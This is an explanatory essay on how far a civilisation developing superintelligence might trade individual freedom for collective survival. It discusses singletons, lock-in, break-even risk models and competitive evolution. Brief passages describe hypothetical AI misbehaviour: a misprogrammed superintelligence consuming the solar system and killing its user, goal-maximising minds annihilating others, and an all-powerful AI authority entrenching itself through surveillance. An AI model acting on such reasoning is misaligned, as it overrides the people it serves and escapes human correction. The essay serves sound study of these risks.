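# Collective Survival and Individual Freedom in an Advanced Civilisation

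## What the question asks

Political philosophers have long asked how much freedom the members of a society should give up so that the society survives. A newer version of the question concerns superintelligence, meaning an artificial mind far more capable than any human in almost every field. A governing power is any authority, human or artificial, that sets and enforces the rules while such minds are being created. It would have unusual means of keeping a civilisation alive and of controlling the people in it. The question is what it may do to individuals for the sake of the civilisation, and whether survival and freedom conflict as often as people suppose.

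The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic statement of the trade in *Leviathan* (1651). People naturally love liberty, he wrote, and they accept restraint because of "the foresight of their own preservation, and of a more contented life thereby". He argued that promises to behave give little security unless some power can punish those who break them. So every person agrees with every other to give up the right of governing himself to one man or one assembly, on condition that the rest do the same. This common power has to last, in Hobbes's view, because people who unite under one command for a single war will fight each other once the enemy has gone.

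In Hobbes, people give up liberty so that the state can protect their own lives. A civilisation that restrains its members so that it will still exist in a million years offers them a worse bargain, since most of them may be no safer in their own lifetimes.

### Lasting and spreading

A survival goal is an aim for a collective as a whole. It can be longevity, meaning that the collective lasts, or propagation, meaning that it spreads and multiplies. Pursuing one often helps achieve the other, since a species living on ten planets will survive the loss of one. The two aims conflict when growth makes the collective less safe.

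An example with invented figures shows how the choice between two societies can depend on whether the goal is longevity or numbers. Both start with ten million people. One stays at that size and is cautious, with a one-in-a-million risk of dying out each year. The other doubles its population every century, but it has weak safeguards and all its settlements depend on one fragile supply network, so it has a 5% chance of total collapse each century. After 1,000 years the cautious society has a 99.9% chance of still existing. The expanding one has about a 60% chance, but if it survives it has some ten billion people, so its expected population is about 600 times larger. After 10,000 years the cautious society still has a 99% chance of existing, while the expanding one has well under 1%. Someone who wants longevity would therefore choose the cautious society, while someone who wants the most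 people a thousand years from now would choose the expanding one.

A society that aims to last has a motive to forbid dangerous experiments, while one that aims to spread has a motive to pressure its members to have children or settle new land.

Both goals differ from avoiding existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition covers one of the disasters Bostrom lists, a world government that uses surveillance or mind control to secure itself against revolt and then stops progress for good. He gives *Brave New World* as the familiar picture of it. Such a society might last for millions of years, so a civilisation could achieve longevity through an existential disaster.

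Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk* (2013) narrows the lost potential to potential for "desirable future development", which raises the question of who decides what is desirable. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank, says that writers more often use "existential risk" to mean only extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, gives Bostrom's broad definition but sets aside scenarios unrelated to extinction.

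The argument that a freedom must be given up because existential risk outweighs it depends on which meaning of the term is intended. If the term covers extinction alone, the loss of freedom counts only as a sacrifice made to reduce the risk. On the wide meaning, a permanent loss of freedom may itself be one of the disasters to prevent, provided that freedom is part of the potential worth protecting.

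### Whose survival

The collective might be a species, a state, a culture or a line of successor minds, and one of these can end while another continues. A state can dissolve while all its citizens live on, and a culture can vanish while the grandchildren of its last members prosper, speaking another language. Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" is broader than any of these. Under that wording, the human species could disappear without an existential disaster, as long as the minds that came after it survived and built a worthwhile future.

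The choice determines who is protected and from what. If the species is what counts, people who want to become something other than human threaten it. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2004) used the term "Human Preservationism" for the view that nobody should be allowed to leave human existence behind, even if every human wished to. He knew of no serious transhumanist who held it. If the line of successors is what counts, nobody has a reason to stop such people from ceasing to be human, but those who prefer to stay human lose their special claim to be preserved.

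Bostrom also raised the possibility that the people now alive are what counts. If a good future has to contain as many of them as possible, then even a smooth transition to an advanced civilisation that came eighty years late would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would have died by then without a breakthrough in extending life. He called this "if" a loaded one and did not try to settle it.

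### Rights, autonomy and volition

"Freedom" covers several things that a governing power could respect separately. A right is a claim that others have a duty to honour. Autonomy is a person's ability to direct their life by their own choices. Volition is either what a person now says they want or what they would want if better informed.

Rights, wants and autonomy do not always occur together in ordinary life. A woman may have a right to emigrate but no wish to leave her town. Her neighbour may badly want everyone in the street to follow his religion, but he has no right to this. A village under a lazy despot may run its own affairs for decades, which gives its people a good deal of autonomy but no right to it, and the despot can end the arrangement at any time. An invalid with a devoted guardian may get everything she wants before she asks for it, yet make no decisions about her own life.

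A person's volition can also be divided between what he wants now and what he would want if he knew more. A smoker wants a cigarette, but might wish he had never started if he could see his own lungs. Following the informed want protects him from his mistakes, but it gives power over him to whoever estimates what he would want.

Suppose a governing power closes a border to keep a dangerous technology from spreading. The woman who would never have emigrated has lost a right, and arguably some autonomy, but nothing she wanted. Two authorities that both sincerely claim to respect people could judge the closure differently. One that considers only what people want could see almost no loss if few had planned to leave, while one that considers rights would have to recognise a loss for every citizen.

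### Three routes to conflict

Hobbes asked why bees and ants can live together without anyone forcing them to. Part of his answer was that their common good is the same as their private good, so each serves the whole by following its own inclination. Among people the two can differ, and a survival goal can cause this in at least three ways.

One is that the goal "make this civilisation last" doesn't mention individuals, so an agent that pursued it literally would protect people only as far as they were useful. In a similar example from Bostrom, people tell a badly programmed superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. More generous goals can also leave individuals unprotected. Goertzel pointed out that maximising happiness and growth is consistent with painlessly annihilating unhappy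 or unproductive minds and replacing them with better ones, unless choice also has value in itself.

In other cases the goal is unobjectionable, and may even have been adopted for the sake of individuals, but the best way to achieve it restricts their freedom. Bostrom imagined that a laboratory has just built an assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of objects to atomic precision. In his scenario, self-copying weapons will be much easier to make with it than any defence against them. He concluded that the world would have to limit the uses of assemblers for a time and enforce the limits through thorough monitoring. Someone could accept this conclusion and still think liberty important. The conflict depends on claims of fact, chiefly that defence will lag behind attack and that no gentler measure would be enough, and the case for the restriction fails if those claims are wrong.

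Competition, by contrast, can produce the conflict without anybody choosing it. Suppose that groups which let their members spend time on what they enjoy grow more slowly, or fight less well, than groups which drive their members hard. After enough rounds of competition, only the hard-driving groups are left. Bostrom developed this worry into an evolutionary argument about the far future. This reasoning also has a premise that could be false, since freedom may make a group stronger.

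Keeping these apart matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Designers can rewrite a goal that omits people, and evidence can show that a restriction is unnecessary. But a single group that reforms itself under competition may lose to the groups that did not. A remedy for competition seems to require an agreement that binds everyone or an authority above all the competitors, and such an authority can find its own reasons to restrict people.

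### Singletons

The most extreme form of such an authority is a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. The universe could hold many singletons, though, if they were too far apart ever to affect one another.

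The definition specifies what the agency can do but not its form. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom also allowed for stranger forms. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, those values and cultures together would count as the agency. A moral code could also qualify if it required its followers to favour each other. Once enough people followed it and could check on compliance, the holdouts would join out of self-interest. Nobody would issue orders in such a world, but a dissenter might find life very hard. By contrast, a singleton could be a machine that people would barely notice from day to day, which would enforce certain background conditions, such as security, and perhaps carry out a few other minimal tasks of government.

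So it would be a mistake to hear "singleton" and think "tyranny". As Bostrom noted, a singleton can contain an enormous variety of independent agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide its policies. What all singletons share is the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which many independent parties each act sensibly and the joint result is bad for all. He listed four that a good singleton could prevent:

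- Arms races, which are costly even when they do not end in war and could end in extinction.
- A race to colonise space that burns up the resources everyone could have shared. The economist Robin Hanson's model predicts this outcome in the absence of a singleton.
- Extreme inequality, where one state, elite or individual gets a decisive technology first and uses it to harm or dispossess everyone else.
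- Evolution towards a dystopia, which a singleton could head off by changing which traits and ways of life prosper.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He argued this partly by extrapolating the growth of human organisation from bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. That trend is a weak basis for forecasting a world with no rival powers. Bostrom acknowledged that some technologies, such as cryptography, could make centralised singletons harder to form. He also granted that if a singleton went bad, the whole civilisation would go bad with it.

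### Lock-in

A bad government matters more if nobody can ever replace it. Lock-in occurs when institutions or values become nearly impossible to change for a very long time. *What is lock-in?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares several definitions. The loosest, from Stafforini and Vandermerwe, requires only that some property of the world will very probably hold for a very long time. That would include cases with no ruler, such as a civilisation that can never recover because it has used up its accessible fuel. Under the physicist Jess Riedel's narrower definition, the values of an artificial general intelligence are locked in if it is a singleton and those values do not change over time.

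Hobbes held that subjects may not rightly change the form of government once they have instituted it, though people have overthrown governments regardless. Lock-in is a similar idea, but it concerns what anyone would be able to do. Bostrom suggested that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might make a singleton perpetually stable by letting it stop internal challenges from ever emerging.

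The term applies whether the locked-in state is good or bad, and a guarantee of basic rights could in principle be as permanent as a dictatorship. It is unclear how likely any of this is. *Weak point in "most important century"*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, discusses the idea that advanced AI could lead to societies that are stable for billions of years. Its author relies on that idea elsewhere, but he ranks it among the weakest points of his argument and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

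### How the question arose

The discussion of survival and freedom under superintelligence took shape between 2001 and 2005, much of it on the SL4 e-mail list. In 2001 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published a theory of "Friendly AI". It included a scenario in which a superintelligence, the "Sysop", would act as a kind of operating system for the world and keep people from harming one another. Goertzel (2002) replied that friendliness to humans was too specific a value to remain the top goal of a mind that kept rewriting itself. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Bill Hibbard (2003) complained that the plan neglected politics, since it dismissed government regulation of AI as unnecessary and probably unworkable.

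By 2004 the disagreement had moved to what a superintelligence should aim at. Goertzel weighed an AI dictator built for stability against an AI built to promote happiness, growth and choice. In May 2004, Yudkowsky revised his account of the objective in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Extrapolated volition is an estimate of what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. Meanwhile, Bostrom had been working on how competition could lead to conflict. In a mailing-list message from October 2004, Michael Wilson quoted Bostrom as saying that he had just completed an essay, half-written since 2001, on how evolution could lead "upward" into dystopia. Bostrom's note on singletons followed in 2005.

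## How much freedom a survival goal would trade away

A restriction that makes a civilisation safer extends the time it can expect to last, but people lose something by living under the restriction. If the gain and the loss are measured on one scale, a short calculation gives the largest loss worth accepting. Many people would refuse to measure freedom this way, but they can still use the calculation to see which assumptions an argument for giving up a freedom depends on. The numbers below are illustrative unless attributed to a named author.

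### A break-even model

Suppose a civilisation faces the same risk of extinction, *h*, in every century. It can then expect to last about 1/*h* centuries, or ten centuries at a 10% risk and twenty at 5%. If each century it survives has a value of 1, the expected value of its whole future is also about 1/*h*.

Its government now considers a permanent restriction, such as a ban on private laboratories. The ban would lower the risk to *h′* and take away a fraction *c* of the value of every century. The expected value of the future under the ban is (1 − *c*)/*h′*, and this is more than 1/*h* only if

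*c* < 1 − *h′*/*h*

A ban that cut the risk from 10% to 5% would therefore be worth up to half the value of every century to come, while a ban that cut it from 10% to 9% would be worth up to a tenth. Only the ratio matters, so a cut from 1% to 0.5% also justifies giving up as much as half. (If the century in which the civilisation dies counts for nothing, the limit for a cut from 10% to 5% is about 53% instead of 50%. The difference shrinks as the risks get smaller.)

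Most restrictions address one danger among several. If engineered diseases make up a tenth of the total risk, a restriction that eliminated them would lower the total by a tenth and could justify a loss of at most 10%. A government that mentions only the danger it wants to prevent will overstate what the restriction is worth.

Thorstad (2023) showed how much this omission can matter in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He reworked Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the cost of saving future years of life by reducing biological risks. They had assumed that the population would stay at ten billion for a million years, with no allowance for other causes of extinction. When Thorstad instead assumed a total extinction risk of 20% a century, the cost of saving a year of life in one version of the estimate rose from $31–$1,600 to $12,500–$625,000.

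### A single dangerous period

The danger may instead lie in one period, such as the creation of superintelligence, after which the survivors are safe for a very long time. Suppose the chance of surviving that period is 5/6, and a permanent restriction on freedom would raise it to 11/12. The 5/6 matches the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe by 2100, which *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) cites as an example of pessimism about existential risk.

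This restriction also halves the risk, but it is worthwhile only if (1 − *c*) × 11/12 is more than 5/6, which requires *c* to be below 1/11, or about 9%. The limit is much lower than 50% because halving a single risk of one in six improves a civilisation's chance of reaching the same future by only a tenth, whereas halving a risk that returns every century doubles the time it can expect to last. A single dangerous transition is therefore a poor argument for heavy permanent controls.

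The same limit applies to the chance that the protecting authority becomes a tyranny that destroys everything of value. If the restriction does no harm while the authority behaves well, it is worthwhile only if this chance is below about 9%. If the restriction instead permanently removes 5% of the future's value even under good rulers, the acceptable chance of such a tyranny falls to about 4%.

A temporary restriction needs a much smaller gain in the chance of survival to justify it than a permanent one does. A century is 0.01% of a million-year future. Even if life during that century were worth nothing, the restriction would make up for that loss by raising the chance of survival from 83.33% to 83.34%. Almost any temporary measure passes this test, including imprisoning the entire population. People imprisoned for life might object that they had no share in the other 9,999 centuries.

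The test also assumes that the restriction will end. Suppose it has a 1% chance of becoming permanent, which would halve the value of the future. This adds an expected loss of 0.5%, fifty times the loss from the century of restriction itself. Since emergency powers can outlast the emergency, how likely they are to end may matter more than how harsh they are.

### Four ways to count freedom

None of this explains where *c* comes from. One option is a pure longevity goal, which counts only how long the civilisation lasts. It sets *c* to zero whatever freedom people lose, so every restriction that lowers the risk passes. Suppose that total control over where people live, what they read and whom they meet would cut the risk from 10% a century to 9.99%. The civilisation could then expect to last about one year longer, and someone with a pure longevity goal would have to accept that control.

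Another option is to weigh freedom against survival, so that *c* is positive and people argue about its size. Here *c* is the share of life's value that a restriction removes, which may differ from the share of freedoms it removes. A ban on owning a centrifuge makes most people's lives no worse, while a ban on criticising the government may make them much worse. If life under a restriction would be worse than no life at all, *c* is greater than 1, and no gain in safety can justify the restriction, because prolonging that civilisation only makes matters worse.

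The model also doesn't account for how a loss of freedom is distributed, because it uses only the average. An average loss of 5% could mean a slight restriction on everyone or the loss of all freedom for one person in twenty.

Someone could instead give freedom absolute priority, ranking outcomes by the total freedom they contain and using other goods, such as wealth and health, only to break ties. This person may still favour some restrictions, because an extinct civilisation has no free people. A decade of harsh restrictions could leave far more freedom in total if it prevented extinction. By the same reasoning, they might imprison a few innocent people to keep many others free.

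A side constraint would rule that out. It is a right that limits what anyone may do to a person, whatever the goal, so it removes some options before the calculation starts. Whether such a limit should hold even against extinction is a moral question outside the model's scope.

If permanent monitoring of all private conversations cut the risk from 10% a century to 8%, the break-even loss would be 20%.

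- Someone who cares only about longevity accepts the monitoring.
- Someone who weighs freedom accepts it if they put the loss at 15%, and rejects it at 30%.
- Someone who puts freedom first compares the total freedom in about 12.5 monitored centuries with the total in ten unmonitored ones.
- Someone who thinks people have a right to private conversation, and treats it as a side constraint, can reject the monitoring without knowing the risk.

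### Surviving and flourishing

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) offered a way to weigh survival against everything else that makes a future good, by expressing the future's expected value as the product of two factors. "Surviving" is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, for instance from extinction. "Flourishing" is how good the future will be if humanity avoids such a loss, as a share of the best feasible future.

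His main example assumes an 80% chance of survival and a flourishing level of 10%, meaning that a surviving future would be a tenth as good as it could be. He described these figures as close to his own views. Eliminating the risk would add 20 percentage points to the chance of survival, and so add 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making the surviving future perfect would add 72%, 36 times as much. On these numbers, raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

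With the same numbers, an 80% chance of survival and flourishing at 10% give an expected value of 8%. A governing power that made survival certain would therefore be worthwhile only if it left flourishing above 8%. It could not take away as much as a fifth of the value of a future that was already mediocre.

MacAskill also gave a reason, which he credited to Philip Trammell, to value rescue less than the multiplication suggests. A world that needs saving from extinction is more likely than others to be uncoordinated or badly directed, so its future will probably be worse than average. This seems to apply especially to a world that survives only because somebody has taken drastic control of it.

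How much this approach protects freedom depends on what flourishing includes. MacAskill's suggestions for improving the future include preventing autocracy after advanced AI arrives, and he favours aiming for a society in which many different moral views can flourish. But someone who thought the best future was an orderly paradise whose inhabitants chose very little could use the same two factors. MacAskill also says his approach does not require people to do whatever has the best consequences regardless of the means. He leaves open whether a great future has to come about through a just process.

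The percentages are guesses, and the conclusion depends on them. If a surviving future would be 90% as good as possible, eliminating a 20% risk adds 18% and perfecting the future adds only 8%. MacAskill thinks the best objection to his view is that nobody knows how much people can improve the long-term future other than by preventing catastrophes. He therefore claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority.

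### If the danger never ends

The case for accepting almost any temporary loss of freedom assumed that a million-year future would follow. Thorstad questioned whether people who think the present is very dangerous are justified in assuming this. He started from a model of Ord's in which every century has the same value *v* and the same risk *r*, so that the future is worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. This equals only four centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20% a century, and nearly a thousand centuries' worth if it is 0.1%.

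Suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves all later risks unchanged. The benefit is exactly *fv*, so halving this century's risk is worth half the value of a century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, halving it removes more danger, but the expected future is also shorter, and the two effects cancel out.

This makes temporary restrictions harder to justify again. Suppose a restriction halves the risk for one century, then lapses, and the danger returns to its earlier level. That restriction can justify giving up only about half the value of that century. To keep the benefit, the government would have to renew it every century, and people would have to give up freedom each time.

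In one of Thorstad's variations on the model, cutting the risk by a tenth in all future centuries, from a starting level of 20%, is worth five-ninths of a century. In another, the value of each century grows with the square of time, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 present centuries if the risk is 20%, but about 50,000 if it is 0.2%. The people most worried about extinction therefore have the weakest case for the enormous value of preventing it, unless they also accept what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. He argues that the evidence for this hypothesis is poor.

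How long freedom must be restricted depends on why the risk falls. If a discovery makes everyone safer, a short restriction might be enough. But if the risk falls only because an authority keeps suppressing dangerous technologies, the restriction never ends. Suppose such an authority cut the risk of extinction from 10% a century to 0.01%, including any risk it created itself. By the break-even formula, people should then accept permanently losing up to 99.9% of the value of their lives. Freedom is least secure in this case, though the argument holds only if the authority stays almost perfectly reliable for hundreds of thousands of years.

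Thorstad also objected to how people describe very long futures. Bostrom had estimated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, if the Earth could support a billion people for a billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, a constant extinction risk would have to be below about two in a million per century, so the reduction is less modest than it sounds. Thorstad thinks this risk is astonishingly low to expect when some of the same writers put the present century's risk at 15% to 20%.

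*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Thorstad is too confident that long-run risk is high. It cites Nick Beckstead's view that nobody should be nearly certain that humanity will or won't last a billion years. It also considers the annual risk of 0.1% used by the economist Nicholas Stern, which is close to 10% a century, and the view of another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, that this figure is at least ten times too high.

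Suppose each economist is equally likely to be right about the risk after this century. The expected future is the average of 1,000 and 10,000 years, or 5,500 years, more than five times what Stern's figure alone would give. Halving a 10% risk in the present century would add 5% of that, or 275 years, so an even chance of a safer future is enough for a century of total sacrifice to pass the test again. Thorstad's objection is much weaker against people who don't know whether the danger will persist than against people who are sure it will.

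### Growth against survival

Economists have studied a similar trade, in which people accept some risk of extinction to become richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagined an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year it is used. He acknowledged that he made up the 1%.

His rule is to keep using the AI while the growth is worth more than the lives at risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, or about six times average yearly consumption. A 1% risk is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. People value their lives more as they get richer, and under his rule they should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

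When they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, they should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If welfare instead levels off towards a ceiling, as it does under a standard assumption about how people value risk, they should stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and run a 4% risk. If the AI is twice as dangerous, at 2% a year, they should shut it down at once in either case.

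Jones found that, if welfare has a ceiling, people should accept a one-off extinction risk of only about 7% in exchange for infinite wealth. When he supposed that AI would also halve the death rate, and so double life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk rose to 29%, even with 10% growth instead of infinite wealth. It rose because a longer life is the same kind of good as a lower chance of extinction.

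Freedom doesn't appear in these equations, but the sensitivity to diminishing returns probably applies to freedom too. If people value their first few freedoms far more than the rest, a society with many freedoms loses little by giving one up, but each further loss is more serious. An estimate of *c* based on today's mild restrictions would then be a bad guide to severe ones.

Jones's planner also gives no separate value to the collective's survival. He noted that his model treats a 10% chance of everyone dying as equal to the certain death of 10% of people, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think the chance of everyone dying is much worse, so his limits would be too generous for them.

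### Counting only people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asked when superintelligence should arrive, considering only the interests of people now alive. He compared creating it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette.

He assumed that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence succeeded, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching at once has a chance *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%. This is the break-even formula again, with a person's death rate in place of the civilisation's risk of extinction. The limit depends heavily on how much rejuvenation is assumed to extend life. If success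 added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

In practice, people can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. The table gives some of the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, for a case in which safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the row above and adds another.

| Assumptions | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
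|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count for 3% less per year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after success is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People are averse to gambling with their lives | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Even under all the assumptions in the last row, people who started with a 50% risk of catastrophe would launch when that risk was still about 20%.

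They accept so much risk because they could die while waiting. In the simplest version, delay stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to (*m₀* − *m₁*)/(*m₀* + *r*), where *m₀* and *m₁* are the yearly death rates before and after success, and *r* is the rate at which the risk declines. With Bostrom's figures, this threshold is about 19%.

Someone who cared only about the civilisation's longevity would put its own risk of extinction into the same formula. If that risk is 0.1% a year before the launch and almost zero afterwards, the threshold falls to just under 1%. With a starting risk of 20%, existing people would want to wait eight months, whereas this person would want to wait 29 years. At the death rate Bostrom assumed, about half the people alive at the start would die during that wait, so the survival goal would conflict with people's interest in staying alive as well as with their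 freedom.

Existing people's interests also conflict. Bostrom pointed out that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable, who can more easily wait. Any date a governing power chooses will risk some people's lives against their interests.

In his more detailed models, safety work can progress faster once researchers have the finished system to study. The best course is usually to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full use. In one scenario, where the system is five years away and the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is about nine months.

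In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom read Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up AI and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom had written that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he appears to have added that he would call its perspective a possible part of a more complex view, rather than the correct one.

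He also listed ways in which a pause could backfire. Work might move into secret or military programmes, or a short moratorium might become a permanent ban. Governments might also enforce a pause with a control apparatus that pushed the world towards totalitarianism. His formulas omit these dangers, but the break-even model can include the risk of totalitarianism. A pause that halved a one-in-six risk of catastrophe and had no other drawbacks would still do more harm than good if it created more than about a 9% chance of a permanent tyranny that left nothing worth having.

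## How competition and expansion can squeeze out freedom

Competition between groups can take away people's freedom without anyone deciding to trade it for survival. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the rise of farming as an example. Farmers got more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory, even though they were more malnourished and had more disease. Over thousands of years, the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, and nearly everyone ended up living in a way that most people would probably not have chosen.

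Assadi calls an outcome like this an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future could still turn out to be good.

A small difference in growth rates is enough for some groups to outnumber the rest, but only if the difference lasts. Suppose 99% of a population belongs to groups that grow by only 1.8% a year because they leave time for leisure, and 1% belongs to groups that grow by 2% because they don't. After 1,000 years the hard-working groups make up about 7% of the population, after 3,000 years nearly 80%, and after 5,000 years more than 99%.

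### Outsourced minds and endless work

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, challenged what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution will keep leading somewhere good because it has already produced minds, culture and prosperity. He thought the past was poor evidence for this. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, anyone able to ask the question would still live on one of the others and look back on a record of success. And even if past progress was inevitable, evolution could continue to produce complex and intelligent things while everything people value disappeared.

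He gave two scenarios, without claiming that either will happen. The first begins with uploading, which means scanning a human brain in detail and simulating it on a computer. Uploads could copy themselves, and engineers might learn to separate out the parts of a mind that handle particular skills. An upload could then rent a module that does arithmetic better than its own, another to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module to read its goals and manage its personal affairs. Some uploads might prefer to do these things themselves, as some people knit their own cardigans, but more efficient uploads would gradually outcompete them.

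Nobody forces an upload to do any of this, and the executive module may carry out the upload's wishes perfectly. But with each purchase the upload gives up more of its ability to run its own life. In the worst case, none of the resulting bundles of modules is conscious, and a society much richer and cleverer than today's contains nobody who benefits from it. Bostrom did not object to machines replacing biological bodies, as long as the machines were conscious and their welfare mattered. He allowed that a bundle of roughly human size might be the most efficient, since modules have to fit one another, but he saw no strong reason to rely on that.

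In the second scenario the workers stay conscious but do nothing except work. People spend time on jokes, love, art, sport and conversation because these habits helped their ancestors to reproduce. Bostrom saw no guarantee that they would remain an advantage. The fittest way of life might be repetitive labour "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

People can live differently today because their desires don't maximize reproductive fitness. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and few men do. Bostrom expected that if technology and society stopped changing, people would evolve a stronger desire for children or a dislike of contraception, unless culture produced the same result sooner. He pointed to the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control, whose women had nine children on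 average.

Slow reproduction also keeps incomes up. A couple can have about one child a year, and each child takes about fifteen years to mature, so an economy can grow faster than its population. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and their number might double within days. Even if they colonised space in all directions at the speed of light, their resources would grow only as a power of time, while their population could grow exponentially. Any scheme that guaranteed a minimum income would soon run out of money, and without limits on copying, the average income would fall close to subsistence.

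Play might survive as a way of showing off. A peacock's tail signals health because only a healthy bird can maintain one, and wit or dancing may work in the same way. Bostrom doubted that this would protect much. Many such displays serve sexual selection, and uploads would not reproduce sexually. An upload that wanted to prove its abilities could hire an auditor to inspect its mind, which would take fewer resources than a display. Some displays are also wasteful, such as the ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

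Bostrom used "eudaemonic agents" for those who stay conscious and keep up such interests. He described two ways they could lose. They might run out of resources and die out, or they might survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, as a shrinking share of the population, like the leisurely groups in the example above. He counted the second as a disaster too, because their competitors would use up matter and energy that could have supported better lives. Someone who cares mainly about the freedom of people who actually exist has less reason to agree, since those people would keep their freedom.

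### Changing what is fit

Preventing every single-minded competitor from arising would itself take away people's freedom. Bostrom thought prevention would work against copying errors, which error-correcting codes can make negligibly rare. But an upload could also become such a competitor by combining modules in a new way, enhancing its abilities, growing up or coming across a new idea. To prevent all of these, an authority would have to ban personal experiment and social change. Some people alive today would also gladly copy themselves and give up leisure for an advantage, and Bostrom saw no practical and ethical way to make them disappear.

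Bostrom proposed changing which traits succeed. Laws and institutions already help determine who prospers, so a society could tax outsourcing and subsidise whole minds. Suppose, with invented figures, that an outsourced mind produces 110 units a year, a whole mind produces 100, and the two are equally common. If the government takes 6 units from each outsourced mind and gives them to a whole mind, outsourced minds end up with 104 and whole minds with 106. People can still outsource the tasks where it saves most. He did not want to favour eudaemonic agents in every niche, because other agents could do useful work and increase the total resources available.

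A free market might seem to make the subsidy unnecessary, since people who value a full life can spend their own money on it. Bostrom gave three reasons for doubt:

- The more productive agents might rob the others, either openly or by influencing legislation.
- Eudaemonic agents or their descendants might lose their eudaemonic preferences over time, with no equal flow in the other direction.
- A million people might all want such lives to exist in the distant future, and each might leave it to the rest to pay.

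The tax example also shows why he thought only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, could control evolution. The society with the tax produces an average of 105 units per mind. A rival in which everyone outsources produces 110, so it will eventually outgrow the first. The competition is now between societies rather than individuals. A society that foresaw this might drop its policy long before the rival caught up. A singleton has no rival, so it can be less productive than it might be without being outgrown. Hanson (2003) similarly wrote on the Extropians mailing list that only unified control over the universe could take over evolution in the long run.

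Bostrom conceded that eudaemonic agents might survive an open struggle. Unlike plants and animals, advanced agents can form alliances, and they might find ways to bind themselves to an ally permanently. Some eudaemonic agents could then bargain their way into the winning coalition and be safe for good. But such a coalition would be a kind of singleton, reached through a destructive war.

### Hanson's colonisation race

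Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out what competition would do to a civilisation spreading between the stars. Colonists send "seeds" to "oases" such as stars, where each seed grows into a colony that launches more seeds. He assumed the following:

- The first seed to reach an oasis keeps it, because nobody can enforce property rights over places that no one has reached.
- Technology no longer improves.
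- Colonists differ in what they want, and each colony is free to act on its own preferences.
- The process goes on long enough for selection to determine who is at the frontier.

A colony waits for a time *s*, then sends its seeds a distance *x* at speed *v*. One generation therefore takes *T* = *s* + *x*/*v*, and the frontier advances at a speed of *x*/*T*. Let *G* be the average number of seeds from each colony that survive the journey. It equals the number of seeds the colony has the resources to launch, divided by the number it has to launch for one to survive.

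If *G* is above 1 at the frontier, a colony there could launch a little earlier or aim a little farther, lose more seeds, and still have a growing line of descendants. Those descendants pull ahead of everyone else and become the new frontier. This stops only when the frontier reaches the fastest speed a line can sustain, where *G* equals 1 and just one seed from each colony survives, however many it launched.

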